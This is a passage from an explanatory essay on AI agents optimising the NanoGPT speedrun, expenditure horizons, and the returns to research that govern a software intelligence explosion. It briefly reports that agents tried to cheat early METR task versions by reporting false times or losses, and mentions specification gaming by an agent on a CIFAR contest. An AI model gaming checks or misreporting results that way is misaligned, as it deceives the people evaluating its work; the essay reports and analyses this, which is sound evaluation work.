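An agent may seem to discover an improvement that it has read about. METR first ran agents from record 12, the five-minute record of November 2024, but later decided not to use the results. Opus 4.7 wrote during its run that it would "apply known speedrun improvements", and added value embeddings, the change behind record 14. GPT-5.5 didn't mention earlier records, but it made changes very similar to records 18, 22 and 24.

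Starting from record 78 reduces this problem because that record is more recent than the training data of every model tested except Opus 4.8, whose data run to May 2026. When METR asked the models about records after 78, none, including Opus 4.8, could name any. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a model might use an idea it cannot connect with a particular record.

Most human records come from importing or adapting published methods, so an agent that does the same from memory is doing legitimate work. An agent has an unfair advantage if it has seen which methods later worked on this program. METR points out that agents can learn these ideas from public code or from the research literature, which makes it hard to tell the two cases apart.

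The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues has the same problem. Agents are given the code for one record and must reproduce the next, with or without hints. All 19 tasks are based on public records, so a newer model may have been trained on the answers, and a higher score does not necessarily mean it is better at research.

Choosing a good starting program for the agent is hard. A program from 2024 contains no work by agents, but the training data of today's models includes the improvements that came later. A recent program avoids that problem but already includes improvements that earlier agents found. A developer may also have trained its model directly on the speedrun, which would make the agent perform better on it than on other research. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does so.

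Agents also tried to cheat on early versions of METR's task, so METR now lets them edit only the file that builds and trains the model. A protected program times the run, checks that the model is untrained when timing begins, and calculates the loss from the model's predictions, so agents can no longer report a false time or loss.

### Newer models on the optimizer track

METR's July results may already understate what agents can do because, as The Decoder notes, METR did not test Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers all three. It describes 153 runs by 18 models on the speedrun's optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of time.

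Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. It started from a tuned baseline that the leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps but that needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. The best human result was 2,600 steps, from an entry the maintainer had not yet accepted. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 each agent closed.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days | Gap closed |
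|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

These are the best runs, so they overstate the agents' typical performance. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising. Two runs by the same model were typically 54 steps apart after 24 hours, about half of Opus 4.8's gain by then. METR had only one run per model, so its ranking of Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5 could have been luck, but Prime Intellect's runs put them in the same order, which makes luck less likely.

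Fable 5 didn't stall in the way the apple-picking model predicts. It saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so. Its progress slowed sharply, but half of its gain came after the point where most runs stopped. METR saw something similar in newer models, whose gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars, so each doubling of the budget brought about the same extra gain. A straight human line eventually overtakes a logarithmic curve, so a horizon still exists, but the agent has no fixed ceiling.

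According to Prime Intellect, the models proposed similar ideas and differed mainly in how carefully they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or mistook a bug in their own code for a flaw in the idea. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed components that had stopped helping, and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that each made training worse alone but improved it together. A late retest of an earlier idea saved 31 steps.

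Agents three months earlier had been much less careful. In May, Prime Intellect let Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 work on the same track for about two weeks, with access to the internet and human entries. They made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 H200 hours. GPT-5.5 spent hours adjusting the same settings, while Opus 4.7 kept stopping to ask for instructions. Opus 4.7 still reached 2,930 steps, when the human record was 2,990. In August, Fable 5 went about 200 steps lower without access to anyone else's work.

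None of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether the contest or the models were responsible. Results from another contest, for training image-recognition models, suggest that models may also be getting better at introducing new methods. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable set a new best time after introducing progressive resizing, which was new to the program it started from. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly shallow changes. The "specification gaming" in the title means satisfying a goal as stated without achieving its purpose, so every record by an agent needs checking.

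### Why steps do not convert into dollars

Fable 5's result can't yet be reliably converted into an expenditure horizon, because nobody has estimated the hours behind the optimizer track's records. Going from 3,290 steps to 2,726 is a gain of 18.8 log points, which would cost people $47,000 at $2,500 per log point. But that price comes from the later part of the main track's history. At the price before record 19, about $190 per log point, the same gain would cost about $3,600. The human price on the optimizer track could be between these figures or outside them.

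Fewer steps also do not necessarily mean less time, because some steps can take longer than others. Prime Intellect reports its results by time, experiments and tokens, but gives no total cost. At the roughly $24 an hour that Karpathy paid for eight H100s, 8.7 days of computing would cost about $5,000. That estimate excludes the model fees, the higher price of H200s and the runs that Prime Intellect abandoned after a day.

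The results do show that agents differ greatly and that the best improved quickly during 2026. Fable 5 closed ten times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5, one of the two best models in METR's July test. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reached the same general conclusion from METR's wider set of tests and added that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The $3,300 horizon therefore describes the models of mid-2026 and should not be used as an estimate for their successors.

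Agents have done worse in other tests. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, by the company Intology, in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access. They recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months. The result depends on the models tested and the short time limit, and Fable 5 made much of its own progress after its third day.

### People working with agents

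An expenditure horizon compares people alone with agents alone, but many researchers use AI as an assistant. A curve for people and agents working together should lie above both of the others if people know when the AI is worth using, but they don't always know. METR cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues as evidence that people can do worse with AI help than without it. In more recent surveys, however, researchers report that AI makes them about two to four times as productive, though METR notes that both reports it cites urge great caution about such figures.

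*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a small METR experiment from November 2026, gives firmer evidence. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

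The experiment compares two assistants, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with using no AI. It was also a pilot on a single task, and few people had spent months tuning the script beforehand, whereas many had done so for the speedrun. Still, 1.8 is a large difference between two models released within the same year, and it concerns the kind of work a cost curve measures.

If the same speed-up applied to the speedrun, each 1% gain would take people about $1,400 of labour instead of $2,500. The human line would become steeper, and Opus 4.8's gain of 1.5% would be worth at most about $2,100 instead of $3,750. Better assistants therefore shorten the horizon of an agent that works alone, even though AI is contributing more to research. A falling horizon could mean that agents have got worse, that earlier agents have already made the easy improvements, or that people have learned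 to use AI well.

A direct test would have researchers work from the same starting program with and without AI, and record their hours, model fees and experiment costs. METR says such an experiment would be very informative but difficult to organise. For the speedrun, it would also have to last much longer than eight hours, since a single human record typically takes about 24 hours of work.

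## Returns to research effort and self-accelerating progress

Forecasters care about the returns parameter, r, mainly because of what might happen once AI systems do AI research. Today a better algorithm makes models cheaper or more capable, but the number of researchers depends on hiring. If AI did the research, an algorithm that halved the computation needed to run each system would let the same chips run twice as many systems, which would do twice as much research. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), call it a software intelligence explosion when this loop makes progress faster and faster on fixed hardware. Tadepalli writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that some version of the loop already operates, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their research.

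### The threshold at r = 1

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to achieve it. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

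If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Doubling times shrink only when the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time.

The Jones equation gives the same result. It sets the growth rate of efficiency, A, equal to R × A^(−β), where R is research effort and β is the difficulty exponent. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, R is proportional to A, so:

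growth rate ∝ A × A^(−β) = A^(1−β)

In this version of the equation r = 1/β, so the growth rate rises with A if r is above 1 (β below 1) and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Each doubling takes | Successive doublings (days) | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
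| 1 | The same time | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 3 | 37% less time than the last | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 days |

Progress can thus be very fast for a while even when r is below 1. It also can't accelerate forever when r is above 1, because software must have some maximum efficiency. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a fixed amount with each doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero at that limit. They guess the limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first systems that can fully automate AI research. Their assumptions imply about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would bring at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year.

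### Returns in other kinds of software

The most careful estimates of r come from the survey by Erdil and colleagues, who fitted versions of the Jones equation to six fields. The SAT solvers in the table are programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

| Field | Period | Measure of effort | r | Uncertainty |
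|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy-wide productivity | 1948–2014 | Number of researchers | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Stockfish chess engine | 2013–2024 | Tests run | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
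| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

The last four estimates each combine a single overall growth rate with a prior, a range of values assumed before seeing the data. The prior for r has a median of 1, so uninformative data would have left the estimate at the threshold. Only the 90% interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the growth rate used for SAT solvers is among the crudest. It is based on a statement in a paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

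Stockfish is the closest parallel to the speedrun, because it is a public program that people improve in many small, measured steps. It also has much better data than the other software, with 255 observations of its strength. Dividing its yearly growth in efficiency (55%) by the growth in tests (23%) gives an r of about 2.4, but the full statistical fit gives 0.83. The choice of method alone therefore determines which side of the threshold Stockfish falls on.

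Even Stockfish's figure is hard to apply to human labour, because the number of tests reflects contributors' computation as well as their work. The series also includes a jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions. A few such jumps can account for much of a program's total progress, as the speedrun's reported 6.7-second run also suggests.

The productivity estimate has a small standard error only if one assumes that research has some effect. Researcher numbers and productivity rose together so closely that the data could not rule out research having no effect (p = 0.13).

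### From other software to AI

Eth and Davidson put most weight on computer vision, then adjust for what it leaves out. Improvements made after the main training run might double r, and new capabilities might double it again, so their best guess for r is 1 to 4. They reduce this to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year.

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. One way to get there starts from the 1.4 for computer vision:

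- doubling it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces smarter models
- raising it to 4 for improvements after training
- lowering it to 3, because computing power for experiments would stop growing
- lowering it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick up the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware
- lowering it to 1.2, because returns probably worsen as software improves

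The upward adjustments multiply the estimate by about 2.9 and the downward ones divide it by 3.3, so they nearly cancel. Most of the adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. The roughly 60% probability that progress accelerates comes from the range, 58% of which lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out another limitation of the available estimates of r. They use the cost of training a model, but the size of the AI workforce in the feedback loop depends on the cost of running one. The speedrun has the same limitation. Muon, for example, makes training faster but doesn't change the cost of running the finished model. A company could use the saving to train a better model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers the improvement would be worth.

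Tadepalli objects that the usual model treats research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could replace any brilliant researcher. His model separates efficiency, which determines how much research AI can do on the tasks it has mastered, from capability, which determines what share of tasks it has mastered. Each has its own return, and progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. Running more copies of a system doesn't enable it to do new tasks, and if AI masters new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

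From recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would therefore resolve more of the uncertainty than knowing everything else in the model, which is a good reason to study contests like the speedrun.

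### A case for diminishing returns

One participant in an online debate about the explosion used the speedrun as evidence against it. The contest then had 53 optimisations and a total speedup of about 23.5 times. He plotted the speedup and its logarithm against lines of code and GitHub stars, as proxies for effort. Newer improvements were smaller and took more code, so he concluded that returns diminish. He thought the speedrun suggests that gains as large as 23.5-fold are likely in a short time only if AI becomes exponentially faster at research than people are now.

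A critic replied that the standard model predicts a straight line, with a slope of r, only when both axes are logarithmic. None of the plots had two logarithmic axes. A power law flattens on a plot of log speedup against effort whatever the value of r. Even if r is 3, the second $100,000 of work brings a smaller percentage gain than the first. The plots of plain speedup should curve upward if r is above 1 and downward if it is below 1, so they are more informative, but only if code or stars measure effort well.

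Another objection was that an explosion does not need ever-steeper gains, and could happen if speed rose only in proportion to cumulative effort, or even more slowly. Whether this is right depends on what counts as acceleration. At an r of 1, speed rises in proportion to effort and AI-driven progress is exponential. For an r between 0.5 and 1, the same equation gives:

dA/dt ∝ A^(2−β), with β between 1 and 2

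The absolute efficiency gain per month keeps rising, although each doubling takes longer than the last. The plots' author conceded that he had been imprecise and that progress could be very fast while slowing down. He suggested 0.75 as a rough threshold for very fast progress, at which each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before.

Critics also argued that any small part of AI training should run out of improvements much sooner than the whole. He answered that the speedrun was broader than that, because its 53 optimisations had changed the optimizer, attention mechanism, numerical precision, settings and nearly everything else. But he accepted that the contest differs from leading AI development in its scale and fixed data. He also considered whether today's large models could make a gain like the speedrun's early 15-fold one, which could leave room for perhaps a 100-fold improvement.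 He doubted it, because the original NanoGPT was a short program written to be easy to read, while companies have already optimised their own programs heavily.

His answer about breadth is only partly convincing, because an entrant can change every component and still run out of ways to reach one particular loss in a run of a minute or two. But the contest was not close to its limit at the time. The 39.9 seconds reported in autumn 2026 is a 68-fold speedup, almost three times the speedup he was discussing.

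### Why the same contest supports both conclusions

Taken literally, METR's finding of a stable cost per 1% implies the opposite. If β is zero, r has no upper limit, and under the feedback loop each doubling would take half as long as the last. METR does not draw this conclusion, although both analyses used largely the same records.

Part of the conflict comes from different measures of effort. Suppose training becomes twice as fast, and entrants still spend the same number of hours on each log point but write twice as much code for it. Measuring effort in hours then gives a β of 0, well below the threshold for accelerating progress, while measuring it in lines of code gives a β of 1, exactly at the threshold. Code and stars are both poor proxies for effort, but the hours behind METR's finding are mostly estimates by an LLM judge that is rarely shown failed work.

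The choice of period makes at least as much difference. A curve fitted to the contest's whole history until April 2026 gives an r of about 0.5, while the records after January 2025 give a β of 0 to 0.2, or an r of at least 5. However, the estimate from the later records is too noisy to rule out a β above 1.

If r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles, it also depends on when the count of effort starts. In April 2026, r ranged from 0.8 to 2.0 or more depending on how much past work was included, so the same gains can fall on either side of the threshold.

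It is safer to return to the toy model and ask whether the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, which does not depend on the starting point. The fall from 81.8 to 39.9 seconds after April was slightly more than one doubling. At 16 hours per log point, it should have taken 1,150 hours. If β were 1, the cost per log point would have risen in proportion to speed, by a factor of about 2.2 between the midpoints of the two periods:

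72 log points × 16 hours × 2.2 ≈ 2,500 hours

An estimate of the hours spent between April and autumn could therefore help decide the matter, but it would have to be accurate to well within a factor of two. It would also have to include the work of AI agents, because otherwise we could mistake a switch to cheaper labour for ideas becoming easier to find.

Even a favourable β would describe only research by people. For progress to keep accelerating, AI systems must keep finding improvements as people do, but the agents that METR tested mostly stopped after gains of about 1%.

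### Experiments as a separate limit

The derivation so far assumes that labour is the only input to research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes one of the main objections, that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the chips available for experiments stay the same, each researcher can test only half as much.

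One of the two speedrun contributors METR interviewed said the bottleneck was ideas rather than computing power. This is plausible, since the program trains in a minute or two and each record made the next test shorter. AI companies, by contrast, have used much of their efficiency gain to train larger models, so full-scale tests haven't become cheaper in the same way.

The whole field's growth rates show how much this could matter. The author of the speedrun plots noted that companies had needed about five times as much computing power and three times as much labour each year to improve efficiency threefold. If only labour mattered, efficiency and effort would have grown equally fast, so r would be 1. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose that labour therefore contributes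 a third of research input and computing power contributes two-thirds:

growth in research input = 3^(1/3) × 5^(2/3) ≈ 4.2 times a year

r for both inputs together = ln 3 / ln 4.2 ≈ 0.76

r for labour alone = 0.76 / 3 ≈ 0.25

With hardware fixed, only labour's share keeps growing, so the last figure should be compared with the threshold. Replacing the threefold yearly gain with Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold raises that figure to about 0.53, still below 1. This is a rough illustration, since a share of costs may not equal a share of the contribution to progress. It also assumes that labour can replace computing power to a moderate degree.

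Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far that replacement goes, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage rise in computing power per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce computing power, and the usual threshold for r applies. If it is below 1, additional labour eventually adds almost nothing, and progress can accelerate only if β is negative, which means that improvements get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because it would produce an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers.

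METR's result looks much less dramatic in the second case. If β is zero and experiments limit progress, efficiency would keep growing at a constant percentage rate.

The same data support both cases. When Whitfill and Wu measured research computing in operations, they found an elasticity of 2.58. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had bought far more of it per employee, which is what we would expect if they could easily replace employees with computing. When they instead measured how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models had grown so fast that an experiment of this size had become more expensive relative to wages.

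The second result depends on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research computing to training computing for only one company in one year (one to three, at OpenAI in 2024), and applied it to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The speedrun fits their first model better because its experiments shrink as the program improves, but this is weak evidence about which model fits a company that keeps enlarging its experiments.

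Eth and Davidson suggest several ways round the limit. AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and work on methods that need less computing power. They could also extrapolate from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of the computation. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. Testing at a thousandth of full size gives a one-time thousandfold increase in the number of experiments. For that number to keep up with a growing workforce, researchers would have to keep shrinking reliable tests relative to the final model.

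Small tests also miss improvements whose benefits appear only at large scale. If a handful of these account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests they might, part of the historical progress came from training larger models and would stop if computing power stopped growing. The speedrun is useful here because its entrants kept finding improvements for two years with a fixed target and fixed chips. However, many of the techniques they borrowed came from researchers whose computing power kept growing.
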